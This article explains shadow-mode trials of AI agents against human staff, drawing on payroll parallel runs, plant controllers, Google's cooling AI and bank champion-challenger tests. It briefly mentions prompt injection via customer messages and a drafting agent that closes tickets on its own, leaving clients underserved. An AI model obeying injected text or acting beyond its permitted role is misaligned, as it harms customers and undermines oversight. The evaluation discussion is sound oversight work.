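# Running AI agents in shadow alongside human workers before launch

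## What running an agent in shadow means

Running an AI agent in shadow means giving it the same cases that an organisation's staff are handling, as they come in, and recording what it would have done with each one. Only the staff's decisions take effect. At the end of the trial, the organisation compares the two sets of decisions to help it decide whether to let the agent act. Payroll departments, plant engineers, banks, web companies, carmakers and hospitals all used some version of this practice before anyone applied it to AI agents.

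### The agent and its tools

An AI agent here means a language model (a program that has learned to write text from large amounts of existing text) with access to other software. It reads a case, calls a software tool, reads the result, and continues for several steps until it finishes the case or hands it to a person. The tool may search an order database or send money. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which only answer questions, and from older office automation, which follows fixed steps. *AI Agents in Action* (World Economic Forum, 2026) also classifies a system as automation, not an agent, if someone has scripted every step in advance.

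Agents are risky to try out because they can act. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, an agent can attempt what generative AI may only describe, so a small mistake can become a mass email or a bulk change to records. One precaution is to test the agent in a sandbox, an imitation of the working environment where nothing irreversible can happen. The World Economic Forum recommends this but concedes that no sandbox fully reproduces the complexity of live operation. In shadow mode, the agent works on live cases but cannot act on them.

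### One case on the refund desk

Suppose an online retailer's refund desk handles 10,000 requests in the month of the trial. Its rules resemble those for the refund agent in *trajectory-judge* (2026), a paper on grading agents' step-by-step records. The agent must verify who the customer is, look up the order, read the policy for that item and confirm eligibility before moving any money. It must refund exactly the authorised amount, escalate the request if the customer is not eligible, and claim nothing in its reply that the records do not support.

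At 10:02 a.m. a customer writes that the zip on an $80 jacket has broken after five weeks. The ticketing system puts the request in a worker's queue as usual and sends a copy to the agent. The agent verifies the customer, finds the order and opens the returns policy, which allows 30 days. It concludes that the customer is not eligible and tries to escalate the request to a supervisor. The shadow software intercepts and logs the command, so nothing reaches the supervisor. At 10:40 the worker opens the same request, knows that faulty goods fall under a different clause, refunds the $80 and replies to the customer. Overnight a program pairs the two decisions by ticket number and marks the case as a disagreement.

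The worker's refund is the *live decision*, the one that takes effect. The agent's escalation is the *shadow decision*, the action the agent would have taken on the same case. *Shadow mode* means running a system on live cases and recording its outputs without letting them take effect. The jacket case is an example of a *silent shadow* because the worker decided without seeing the agent's output. In a *visible shadow*, workers see the output but still make the decision.

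Koch and Wellbrock use the term a little more loosely and allow "real or realistic cases". The stricter definition is better, because invented cases, however realistic, contain only the difficulties that someone thought to include. Software engineers use the term for a comparison between two versions of a program. In AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud business, a shadow test sends a copy of live traffic to a new version of an agent and compares its outputs with those of the current version. Both versions can receive identical input at the same moment. On the refund desk, however, the comparison is with a worker, who answers 38 minutes later, perhaps after a call to the warehouse that never appears in the agent's copy of the case.

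Language models have already run in shadow alongside professionals. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda Health, a clinic operator, randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to a tool that used a language model to advise them during patient visits. For the other half, the tool called the model in the background and logged its responses without showing any alerts, so that Penda could learn which alerts those clinicians would have received. The tool took no actions of its own, so it was not an agent in the full sense, but an agent in shadow would be set up the same way.

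### What the logs yield

Most people will first ask for the *agreement rate*, the share of cases in which the live and shadow decisions match under a stated matching rule. Suppose the worker and the agent make the same choice between refunding, refusing and escalating on 9,200 of the 10,000 requests. The agreement rate is 92%. If the rule also requires the same amount of money, and the amounts differ in 300 of those cases, the rate drops to 89% even though the agent hasn't changed. An agreement rate quoted without its matching rule is therefore close to useless.

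The disagreements are more useful than the rate because someone can read them. In the jacket case, the agent missed a clause. In another, the worker may have paid a customer who had already had a refund. The log doesn't show whether the agent or the worker was right, so someone has to judge that afterwards. ezrules' *shadow deployment*, a documentation page for a rule-checking program, explains that shadow results arrive without labels, so a user can count the differences from production but doesn't automatically know which decisions were correct. *Shadow mode deployments* (2020) describes how one team judged the shadow decisions of software that classified text. The system turned a sample of the decisions into review tasks, and staff checked them by hand. Within days, the team knew the classifiers' precision (the share of flagged items that should have been flagged) and recall (the share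 of items that should have been flagged that the classifiers caught).

Sometimes the agent and the worker may disagree only because the order database timed out, or because the agent lacked a photograph that the worker could open. To tell these cases apart from bad decisions, the retailer needs a record of every tool call. The Government of Canada advises departments to log the tool's name, the time, the outcome and the type of parameters passed, and to keep the raw values only where oversight, security or program integrity requires them.

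Koch and Wellbrock expect shadow mode to expose missing data, fragile connections between systems, needless escalations and prompt injection, in which text in a customer's message acts as an instruction to the agent. Their position paper has no field data, so these are predictions. They also expect shadow mode to expose the hidden work of employees who correct the agent, but a silent shadow can't do this because employees never see the output they would correct.

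Some experimental evidence suggests that live running finds faults that a sandbox misses. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to embodied agents, such as those that control robots, first in a sandbox and then in shadow. The sandbox accounted for 60% of the faults detected and shadow running for the other 40%. Unstable retrying, where a system repeats a failed action erratically, appeared only in shadow, under live timing. A weakened ability to recover from errors appeared fully in the sandbox, so shadow running added nothing there. The percentages depend on the mix of faults in that experiment, which compared software versions and involved no human staff. The finding about timing is the useful one for the refund desk, because an agent there will also encounter slow databases and half-updated records.

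The logs also record how long the agent took on each case and what its computing cost. If a case costs 12 cents, the shadow month costs $1,200 on top of the desk's full wages. These figures do not establish a saving. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) points out that shadow operation adds an agent beside the existing work and does not by itself demonstrate that the agent can replace any of it. The shadow month also does not measure how many hours the retailer's staff would spend on escalations, complaints and repairs if the agent took over cases.

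### Replay, approval of drafts and canary release

People often mention shadow mode alongside other ways of trying out an agent. These methods can differ in whether the case is live, whether a worker sees the output before the case is settled, and whether the output takes effect.

| Practice | Live case? | Worker sees the output first? | Output takes effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of old cases | No | No | No |
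| Silent shadow | Yes | No | No |
| Visible shadow | Yes | Yes | No, the worker makes a separate decision |
| Approval of drafts | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the worker approves |
| Canary release | Yes | Not as a rule | Yes, on a small share of cases |

Replay, which some fields call backtesting, runs stored cases through the agent. The retailer could replay last year's refunds in an afternoon and do it again after every change, which it can't do with a live month. But old records can reveal what the worker decided. The file on a jacket from last March already shows the refund, so an agent that looks up the order sees the worker's decision unless someone has restored the file to its earlier state. Old cases also reflect old policies and products. ezrules treats replay and shadow running as complements, since replay covers only historical events and shadow running only live traffic.

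The practice most easily confused with a visible shadow is draft approval, which Koch and Wellbrock call "prepare-and-approve". The agent prepares a record, an email or a booking, and a person confirms it. When a worker at the refund desk approves the agent's draft, that draft triggers the refund, whereas in a visible shadow the worker still enters a decision separately. Approval also produces a different statistic, the override rate, which is how often workers reject or change what the agent prepared. Koch and Wellbrock warn that a very low override rate may reflect an excellent agent or workers who have stopped checking. A silent shadow avoids that ambiguity because the worker decides without seeing the draft.

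An agent limited to drafts can still cause changes. The Government of Canada gives the example of a service agent meant only to draft replies and route cases. Some of those steps automatically mark a ticket as resolved in the ticketing system, so the agent starts closing tickets during a surge, and some clients receive incomplete service. Closing a ticket is a *side effect*, a change that a run makes outside its own log, and shadow mode has to prevent all side effects.

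In a *canary release* the new system acts on a small share of real cases. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) gives ten percent as an example, with the old system handling the rest and automatically taking over again if the new one's scores fall. On the refund desk, the agent would actually pay or refuse ten percent of requests, or 1,000 a month. Switching it off would protect the next customer but would not recover money already paid. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests that a canary may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises, while shadow mode or human approval may suit one that changes records or triggers outside workflows. It adds that even a canary needs an explicit stop condition and someone with the authority to stop it.

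These practices usually follow one another. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) puts replay first, then shadow mode, then a canary. The *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) also describes shadow running as the usual first step of deployment, but says a direct switch to full use can follow. Koch and Wellbrock's 90-day plan for small firms sets aside days 46 to 70 for building a prototype and running it in shadow, followed by two weeks of human approval on standard cases. The shadow run would therefore last less than a month, and at many small firms it would cover far fewer cases than the refund desk's 10,000.

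### Open loop and closed loop

Bista calls shadow mode passive because the new system only logs what it would have done while the existing one acts. This kind of test is called *open-loop evaluation*, which means scoring proposed actions against a record of events that those actions cannot affect. In *closed-loop evaluation*, the system's own actions determine what it faces next.

In the jacket case, suppose the agent had proposed asking the customer for a photograph of the zip. The worker paid without asking, so the log cannot show whether the customer would have sent one or given up in annoyance, or what the agent would have made of the photograph. The log misses little when a case takes a single decision, but it may miss a great deal when a case has many steps. At the end of the month, the retailer has 10,000 decisions that nobody carried out, and it has to work out how much they reveal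 about how the agent will perform when it pays and refuses real customers.

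## Parallel running of business systems and plant controls

Organisations that replace a payroll system or an accounting ledger often run the new system alongside the old one for weeks without letting the new one's output take effect, a practice called *parallel running*. Like the retailer, they then have to decide what the results prove. Their problem is easier because both systems apply the same written rules, so someone can in principle explain every difference between them.

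### How a parallel run works

Suppose a hospital that pays its nurses every fortnight is testing a new payroll system. Clerks enter rosters, sick leave and overtime into the old system as usual. The same data also go into the new system, automatically if the two can share a feed and by hand if they can't. Both systems calculate everyone's pay, but only the old system's payment file goes to the bank.

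The project team then compares the two outputs line by line, because errors can cancel out in the totals. If the new system overpays one nurse by $500 and underpays another by $500, the two payrolls still add up to the same sum. Errors can also cancel out within a payslip, so the team checks gross pay, each allowance, tax and deductions separately.

Some differences are too small to investigate. One system may round each shift to the nearest cent while the other rounds only the fortnight's total. The team sets a tolerance, the largest difference it will ignore, perhaps two cents a line. It also needs a limit on the sum of the ignored differences, because overpaying each of 78,000 employees by one cent comes to $780 every fortnight.

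The team has to find the cause of every difference above the tolerance. If the old system pays a nurse $3,214.60 and the new one pays her $3,189.10, the missing $25.50 may be a night allowance that someone set up wrongly in the new system. A clerk may also have entered a late shift change after one system had closed for the fortnight, or the old system may have been overpaying her for years. The team should repair the new system if the allowance is wrong, improve the data feed if the entry was late, and leave the new system as it is if the old one was wrong. After any repair, the team runs the same fortnight again, because changing one allowance can break another.

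The run should last at least one full business cycle, which for a payroll is much longer than a fortnight. Public holidays, back pay after a wage agreement and year-end tax statements all involve rules that don't apply in an ordinary pay period. A ledger's cycle includes month-end and year-end closings. An organisation that can't sustain a year of double work can run a few live periods and replay stored data for the rest, though replay would have the same drawbacks as for the refund desk.

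Once the new system meets the agreed criteria, it can take over paying people, while the old one keeps running as a backup until the organisation switches it off.

Other changeover methods cost less than parallel running. In a *direct changeover*, the new system replaces the old one all at once, which saves the work of running both but leaves no old system to fall back on. *Phased adoption* moves one department or function at a time. This limits how many people an error can reach, but the new system's output takes effect from the first day of each phase, as in a canary release. An organisation can also combine methods, for example by running both systems in parallel for one department before moving the others.

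### The payroll at Queensland Health

Queensland Health, the Australian state's public hospital service, switched to a new payroll system on 14 March 2010. According to the Queensland Audit Office's *Information systems governance and control* (2010), the service had about 78,000 staff under 13 industrial awards, with more than 200 allowances and over 24,000 combinations of calculation groups and rules. The old system, LATTICE, had been in use since 1997, and its supplier no longer supported it.

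The responsible government departments told the auditors that they had done a parallel payroll run on a sample of 10% of employees. That is a small sample for so many rules. If a rare combination of rules applied to only five employees, a random 10% sample would miss all five about 59% of the time.

Three years later, *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry*, by the former judge Richard Chesterman (2013), quoted an expert witness, David Manfield, on the same point. Manfield said that the project had decided early on not to perform a "full parallel payroll test" against LATTICE, and that nobody revisited the initial assumptions when the defects and manual workarounds accumulated.

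Other tests could not fill the gap. A trial in November 2008 covered 59,193 employees, about three-quarters of the workforce, but it measured how long the pay run took. In the acceptance tests, consultant Brett Cowan ran real pay scenarios through the system, and many produced the wrong pay or none. These tests covered only a sample, and Chesterman concluded that the untested parts probably contained similar defects. IBM, the main contractor, kept changing the code to fix the defects Cowan found. It retested the parts it had changed and those it expected the changes to affect, but did not repeat the full system test.

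Cowan's final report warned of these problems, but the project changed its criteria so that the new system could pass with serious defects unresolved, provided there was a plan for managing them. The managers feared that LATTICE, the old system, would fail and leave everyone unpaid. Chesterman did not consider this a sufficient reason, and thought they should have postponed the launch and arranged further support for LATTICE. This matters for any parallel run because the method only works while the old system can keep going.

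When the new payroll went live, it failed to pay many staff and paid even more the wrong amount. iTnews' *QLD Health payroll bungle to cost $1.25 billion* reports that a later audit by the consultancy KPMG counted 1,010 payroll staff at work each fortnight and more than 130 manual workarounds. In parliament, the state's premier, Campbell Newman (2013), compared the original contract price of $6.194 million with a total of about $1.2 billion by 2017. He was attacking the previous government, and his comparison is not like for like. A senior official told the inquiry that the original estimate was far too low, and the Queensland Audit Office attributed about $65 million directly to the system by the end of March 2010.

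A full parallel run might not have saved the project. Manfield listed the missing test as one of several risks the managers had not considered, and Chesterman also found serious faults in how the state had defined and managed the work. A full run would have shown the managers how many pays were wrong before staff discovered the errors on payday, but the managers had already disregarded one clear warning and might have disregarded that count too.

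### The Phoenix pay system in Canada

Canada's federal government made a similar decision with a larger payroll. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) covers the replacement of a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, had planned what the Auditor General calls a pilot of the new system, Phoenix, with one department. This was in substance a parallel run, because the old system would have continued to process people's pay while the pilot showed whether Phoenix worked in a real setting.

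The executives running the project cancelled the pilot in June 2015 because Phoenix had major defects and was unstable, and they had no time to reschedule it without delaying the launch. They launched Phoenix eight months later. The Auditor General found that nobody had assessed the consequences of cancelling the pilot.

The other tests were incomplete too. The auditors reviewed 111 of the 984 functions that the department had planned for the launch. Of those 111, 30 were missing when departments began using Phoenix. Of the other 81, 20% had failed their tests, and the department had not retested them. It had also never tested Phoenix as a whole.

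Phoenix went live in two waves, with 34 departments in February 2016 and the other 67 in April. The original plan allowed seven months between the waves, but the executives cut this to two to save time and money. The main benefit of phased adoption is learning from the first wave, and the shorter gap left little time for that.

About 30% of employees had errors in the pay issued on 6 April 2016. A year later the figure was 51%, and by June 2017 outstanding over- and underpayments totalled more than $520 million. Part of the rise may reflect the second wave, which had not yet moved over in early April 2016. Even so, one pay period is too short a test, because unprocessed requests build up and errors carry into the next period.

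The executives already knew about some of the defects, so they would have learned little about those from a parallel run. For example, Phoenix could not process requests for retroactive pay because the executives had postponed that function to save money. A parallel run can prevent a bad launch only if someone has set the launch conditions in advance and has the authority to enforce them.

### Commissioning a plant controller

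A controller in a chemical plant changes the temperatures and flows that it will measure a minute later, whereas a payroll calculation doesn't change how many hours a nurse worked. Engineers therefore usually introduce plant controllers in stages.

An ordinary controller works like a thermostat, adjusting one valve to hold one measurement steady. An *advanced process controller* coordinates several of these using a mathematical model of the equipment. On a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling them, it might calculate a new steam flow and cooling rate every minute to keep the product pure while using as little energy as possible.

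In the first stage, the controller runs in open loop. It reads the live measurements and calculates its moves, but the software only logs them while operators continue to run the column. Engineers check whether the moves are sensible in direction and size. They can also test the model's predictions before the controller is allowed to act. Suppose an operator raises the steam flow by 2% and the model predicts that the temperature at the top of the column will rise by 1.5 degrees in twenty minutes. Engineers can compare that prediction with the temperature measured twenty minutes later.

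If the controller calls for more steam and the operator doesn't provide it, the controller will probably call for more again a minute later. Adding up an hour of these logged requests would give a total that is far too high, because each one is calculated for a column where the operator hasn't acted on the earlier ones.

Next, the controller's moves appear on the operators' screens as advice. An operator may reject one because a pump is vibrating, and the engineers learn that the controller has no vibration measurement. How people react to advice is a problem in itself, and it would also arise at the refund desk if workers could see the shadow agent's output.

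The engineers close the loop only then, usually one variable at a time. They might let the controller set the steam flow within narrow limits while operators still set the cooling. If the temperature starts to swing, the engineers know to check the steam control first, and they can hand it back to the operators. Once the column has held steady through ordinary disturbances, they widen the limits or add the next variable. They need this stage because a controller that reacts too strongly can cause a swing, measure it and then overcorrect again. Open-loop logs don't contain this behaviour because the controller's moves never reach the column.

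### Cooling Google's data centres

Google's AI first advised staff on cooling its data centres and later controlled the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the first version, from 2016, which recommended settings for the cooling equipment. Staff decided whether to use them. This was closer to the refund desk's approval of drafts than to a shadow run, because a recommendation took effect once an operator carried it out. Gamble and Gao do not describe an earlier silent stage.

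The operators learned from the system, for example that it was better to spread the cooling load over more equipment. But they complained that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. Google announced direct control in August 2018, though Gamble and Gao's published performance chart begins in September 2017.

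Every five minutes the new version reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and chooses the combination that uses the least energy within its safety limits. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The system discards actions in which it has low confidence. It checks the rest against limits the operators have set, and a separate control system at the data centre checks them again before carrying them out. The system is monitored continuously for breaches of the limits, and if one occurs, the plant switches smoothly to a neutral state. The cloud software and the plant communicate constantly, conventional rules serve as a backup, and an operator can take over at any time.

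Google also restricted the system to a narrower range of settings than it might have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result. Gamble and Gao do not mention handing over one variable at a time, but the narrow range served a similar purpose. Energy use per unit of cooling improved on past performance by 12% at launch and by about 30% after nine months.

DeepMind, the Google-owned company that helped build the system, had earlier reported a 40% cut in the cooling bill. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) attributes savings of about that size to the period when staff still applied the recommendations by hand. This does not necessarily mean that automation made the cooling less efficient, since the figures may use different measures and the automatic version had tighter limits. The figures are also the company's own, and Gamble and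 Gao do not say how often safeguards activated or operators took back control.

An operator told Gamble and Gao that he was amazed to see the system use winter conditions to produce colder water than normal, which saved energy. This supports running a trial through a full cycle, since a trial that ended in September would not have shown this behavior.

### From payrolls to agents

The retailer can borrow much of the payroll method for its refund agent. For every request, it can compare the agent's decision, amount and reply separately with the worker's, and require a cause for each disagreement, such as a missing photograph, a late database update, a misread policy or a mistake by the worker. The cycle it tests should include the weeks after Christmas, when people return gifts they didn't buy themselves, and any sale with special terms. If engineers change the agent's instructions halfway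 through, the earlier results come from a different agent, so they need to rerun the old cases as well as the ones they meant to fix.

The payroll standard of success does not apply to refunds. Two payroll systems with the same inputs and rules should give the same result to the cent, so a difference outside the tolerance means that something is wrong with the data, the timing or one of the systems. But two competent refund workers can read the same policy and disagree about whether to make a goodwill payment to a loyal customer whose jacket arrives two days late, and a supervisor might defend either choice. The retailer therefore needs to add legitimate difference of judgement to its list of causes, a category that a payroll team should hardly ever need. A busy reviewer may be tempted to use it for every case that is hard to explain.

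Unlike a refund agent, which normally only proposes an action, a controller also predicts what will happen after an operator's move, and the plant's response soon shows whether the prediction was right. The retailer could test at least part of the agent's understanding in shadow by asking it to predict, say, whether the customer will write again after the worker's reply.

Staff do much of the extra work in these trials. When two payroll systems can't share a data feed, clerks enter everything twice and then check for differences, all within the normal pay timetable. At Queensland Health, payday came less than 48 hours after the pay run finished, and staff already needed that time for late corrections. A long parallel run also requires an employer to keep people who can operate the old system, though the new system is often meant to eliminate their jobs. In Canada, the government expected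 its wider pay reform to save money partly by replacing about 1,200 pay positions with 550.

Workers don't have to enter each case twice when an agent runs in shadow, because software copies the case to the agent. But someone who knows the work still has to explain where the agent and the workers disagree, and explaining 800 disagreements at ten minutes each would take 133 hours. In a silent shadow run, the workers get no help from the agent in return, and it may take over part of their job after the trial.

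## Testing a challenger against the model in use in banking

When two credit models disagree, a bank has to wait, often for a year or more, to see who repays, and it finds out only about the people it lent to. It has no equivalent of the pay rules that a payroll team can look up to settle a disagreement between two systems.

### Two forms of the test

A credit model uses an applicant's income, debts, missed payments and similar information to estimate how likely they are to default, or stop repaying. The bank lends to applicants whose estimated risk is below some cutoff. The model currently in use is the *champion*, and the candidate to replace it is the *challenger*. Banks call two exercises with very different risks champion-challenger testing.

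In the silent form, both models score every applicant, but only the champion's decision takes effect. This is shadow mode with the champion in the human worker's place. In the live form, the challenger decides whether to lend to a small share of applicants, perhaps 5%, chosen at random. This resembles a canary release. Random selection makes the two groups of applicants comparable, and the bank can see whether the challenger's loans are repaid. The silent form puts no money at risk, but it produces no loans to applicants the champion refuses.

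Fraud teams make the same distinction. ezrules offers shadow deployment for a candidate rule that must not affect any payments, and a separate feature for one that should affect some. In its documentation's sample output, the current rule holds 391 of 4,820 events for review and the candidate would hold 612. As with payroll totals, these counts can hide differences between individual cases, since the candidate might hold the same 391 events and 221 more, or 612 others.

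Errors can also distort the count. If the candidate rule crashes on a payment because a field is missing, the program suppresses the error and stores no shadow result for that payment. A rule that crashes on unusual payments may therefore look better than it is. ezrules' *Shipping Rule Changes with Less Guesswork* suggests comparing the number of shadow results with total events.

### What US supervisors require

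The strictest requirement applies to the models that some large banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses, and the US version of the international Basel rules ties the minimum to the riskiness of the bank's assets. Under the rules' "advanced approaches", a bank estimates that risk with internal models. Because low estimates reduce the capital it needs, the bank must complete a parallel run before it can use a model to set its minimum.

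*Qualification process*, the official text for national banks in the eCFR, requires the bank's board to approve a written plan and the bank to send it to its supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), at least 60 days before the proposed start. The run then lasts at least four consecutive calendar quarters. Each quarter the bank reports its capital ratios under both the standard formulas and its own models, but the standard formulas still determine the minimum it must meet.

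Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital. Its risk-weighted assets are $100 billion under the standard formulas, for a capital ratio of 10%, and $80 billion under its own models, for a ratio of 12.5%. During the parallel run, the bank can't use the 12.5% to justify holding less capital. It can use the models for its requirements only after the OCC has accepted the run, confirmed that the bank meets all the other conditions and set a date. The bank can't relax these conditions because the decision belongs to its supervisor, whereas at Queensland Health, the managers who wanted to launch the payroll system could also relax the launch criteria.

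Even so, four quarters is a short test of a capital model. The run can show whether the bank produces the figures reliably from sound data, but it reveals little about losses in a severe recession unless one occurs that year. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7, 2011) warned that risk estimates can become too optimistic in good times.

The requirement may not last much longer. The OCC (2008) and other agencies described a parallel run as part of the qualification process when the advanced approaches took effect. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the agencies proposed on 19 March 2026 to abolish these approaches and replace the two calculations with a single standardised one. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, testified on 1 December that she expected a final vote that month (Schroeder, 2026, for Reuters). If the final rule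 keeps this part of the proposal, banks will have no internal capital models left to test in the parallel run.

For ordinary credit and fraud models, US supervisors have relied on guidance. SR 11-7 called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people with enough influence to get a model changed. Banks were to review each model at least once a year and to compare its output with alternative estimates and actual outcomes. The full guidance also described a parallel outcomes analysis, in which a bank tests both the original and the adjusted model's forecasts against actual outcomes. This is close to the silent form of champion-challenger testing, and it depends on the bank knowing those outcomes.

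The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) warns that people who use a model are less likely to question a result that benefits them. A sales team paid by loan volume will probably look harder at a challenger that refuses more applicants than at one that accepts more. On the refund desk, a manager whose bonus depends on keeping refunds low may investigate every extra payment the agent proposes and ignore its extra refusals.

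In April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the comparison with outcomes and mentions benchmarking against other models, but it sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

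The OCC partly filled the gap for AI in November with a framework for bank examiners. It calls generative and agentic systems "super intelligence", and the OCC (2026) lists credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service among the uses it covers. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* describes considerations such as human approval for consequential decisions, tests of the controls and records detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did. A US bank may therefore have good reasons to run a lending agent in shadow first, but neither the April guidance nor the November framework, which creates no new requirements, obliges it to.

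### Selective labels

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The champion accepts 700 of them, and the challenger, running in shadow, would also accept 700. The two groups share 600 people. The bank lends to the 700 the champion accepted and waits to see who repays.

| Group | Applicants | Does the bank lend? | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models accept | 600 | Yes | 24 (4%) |
| Only the champion accepts | 100 | Yes | 12 (12%) |
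| Only the challenger accepts | 100 | No | Unknown |
| Both models refuse | 200 | No | Unknown |

The champion's default rate is 36 out of 700, or 5.1%. The challenger's 700 would include the same 24 defaults from the shared group, plus an unknown number from the 100 applicants that it alone would accept, because nobody lent to them. If none of those 100 had defaulted, its rate would be 24 out of 700, or 3.4%. If all of them had, the rate would be 124 out of 700, or 17.7%. The challenger is better than the champion only if fewer than 12 of the 100 would have defaulted.

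Outcome data like these, which exist only for cases the live decision allowed to proceed, are called *selective labels*. Fraud models have a similar problem. The cardholder usually complains when the champion lets a fraudulent payment through, but the bank may never learn whether a blocked payment was legitimate.

The challenger's figure of 4% covers only the applicants whom both models accepted, because outcomes are unknown for those the champion rejected. An analyst could easily overlook this gap in the data and conclude that the challenger beats the champion, whose figure is 5.1%.

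A longer trial doesn't solve the problem either. With 100,000 applicants in the same proportions, the bank would estimate the 4% and 12% figures more precisely, but the challenger's rate could still be anywhere between 3.4% and 17.7%.

The silent test does support lending only when both models accept. Among the people the champion accepted, those the challenger would have refused defaulted three times as often as the rest. Under this rule, the bank would make 600 loans instead of 700, with a default rate of about 4% if future applicants resemble these. The trial has tested the challenger as an extra filter on the champion's decisions, but not as a replacement for the champion.

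### Estimating the missing outcomes

*Reject inference* estimates how refused applicants would have behaved by looking at similar people who got loans. Suppose the bank finds borrowers with similar incomes, debts and payment histories to the missing 100, and 9% of them defaulted. The bank then assumes nine defaults among the 100. That puts the challenger's default rate at 33 out of 700, or 4.7%, which makes the challenger look better than the champion.

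This assumes the refused applicants are no riskier than the accepted ones with the same recorded details. The assumption often fails when a loan officer makes the decisions. An officer may refuse someone whose documents look altered and not record the reason. If 20 of the 100 would in fact have defaulted, the challenger's rate would be 6.3%, and the bank would replace its champion with a worse model.

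An automatic champion uses only recorded data, so unrecorded suspicions can't affect its decisions. But if it refuses everyone above a certain level of risk, the bank has no borrowers above that level to compare. The bank then has to assume the repayment pattern below the cutoff continues above it. Some lenders instead look up how refused applicants handled loans from competitors. This method covers only people who found another lender, and assumes they would have repaid the lender that refused them the same way.

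Another remedy uses the fact that some human decision-makers are more lenient than others. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, called their version *contraction*. Suppose two loan officers each receive 1,000 applicants at random. The strict officer accepts 700, and 36 of them default. The lenient officer accepts 900, so the bank knows how those 900 loans turned out. It ranks them by the challenger's estimate of risk and removes the 200 riskiest, which leaves 700, as many as the strict officer accepted. If 28 of those 700 defaulted, the challenger's default rate is 4%, against the strict officer's 5.1%.

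Contraction needs no assumption about what the officers noticed but didn't record, but it does need applicants to be assigned to officers at random or close to it. If the lenient officer works in a wealthier district, her borrowers may repay more often for reasons unrelated to the challenger. The method also keeps the lenient officer's own 100 refusals, although the challenger might have accepted some of those applicants. Like the silent test, it shows how well the challenger filters applicants someone else has accepted.

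In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied this approach to bail in New York City. A court learns whether a defendant would have returned for trial only if the judge releases them, and judges differ in how many people they release. The researchers estimated that an algorithm could reduce failures to appear in court, their main measure of crime, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear.

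Both estimates involve releasing some people whom judges had jailed, so comparing lenient and strict judges isn't enough to establish them. They also depend on assumptions about how those people would have behaved if released, which is the same problem that reject inference has. There is stronger evidence that an algorithm could choose additional people to jail better than stricter judges do.

The most direct remedy is to accept a few of the missing cases at random. Suppose the bank lends to 25 of the 100 applicants whom only the challenger would accept, and two of them default. With so few loans, the true default rate in that group could plausibly be from about 2% to 25%. The challenger's overall default rate would then lie between 3.7% and 7%. That range is much narrower than before, but it still doesn't show which model is better.

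More cases would now narrow the estimate. If the bank had ten times as many applicants and made 250 of these random loans, 20 defaults would put the challenger's overall rate between about 4.2% and 5.1%, so the challenger would probably be at least as good as the champion. If each default cost $5,000, the bank would lose $100,000, less the interest from the borrowers who repaid. The borrowers who defaulted would also have damaged their credit records, partly because the bank lent to them to test the challenger.

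Random acceptance needs the fewest assumptions, but staff must accept every applicant drawn. If they drop the ones who worry them most, the sample will look safer than the group it was drawn from. The bank must also offer these borrowers the same terms, and pursue late payments the same way, as it would after a full launch.

Live champion-challenger testing also provides the missing outcomes, but less efficiently than random loans within the disputed group, which focus the experiment where outcomes are missing. If the challenger decides on a random 10% of the 1,000 applicants, it will make about 70 loans, and only about ten will go to people the champion would have refused. The live test has other uses, such as showing whether the challenger works properly when it has to issue loans.

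### Refunds that the worker refused

The refund desk had 800 disagreements in its month of 10,000 requests. Suppose that in 250 of them the worker refused a refund that the agent would have paid. At $80 each, the agent would have paid another $20,000. The retailer can settle some of these cases by reading the policy, because a customer with a valid claim should get the money whatever happens next. It may also want to know whether paying these refunds would have kept good customers or encouraged false claims, but it never observed how these 250 people would have behaved after a refund.

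Reject inference is risky here because workers know things that the agent's copy of the case doesn't contain. For example, a customer may have admitted on the phone that she tore the zip herself. If nobody wrote that down, her case looks like any other case of a broken zip, and an estimate from similar refunds would make the agent's decision look better than it was.

The comparison of lenient and strict workers is more promising, and a bank with a single automatic champion usually can't make it. It works if the ticketing system hands out requests in turn, but not if supervisors send the difficult ones to experienced staff. The agent would also have to rank the lenient workers' refunds from most to least justified. If it gives only a yes or no for each request, the retailer can't adjust the number of refunds to match a stricter worker's.

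The retailer could also pay one in ten of the 250 at random, which would cost about $2,000. It has to choose them before the worker's refusal reaches the customer, because someone who is refused and then receives $80 may react differently from someone who is paid at once. These 25 cases are no longer in shadow mode. The retailer may reasonably exclude suspected fraud, but then it won't learn how the agent handles fraud. As with the bank's 25 loans, one month of payments will give only a rough estimate.

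The outcome of a refusal is also less certain for refunds than for loans. A bank that refuses an applicant knows it won't lose money on that loan, but a customer who is refused a refund may accept the decision, complain, reverse the card payment or never shop with the retailer again. So when the worker paid a refund that the agent would have refused, the log records what the customer did afterward but not how they would have reacted to a refusal.

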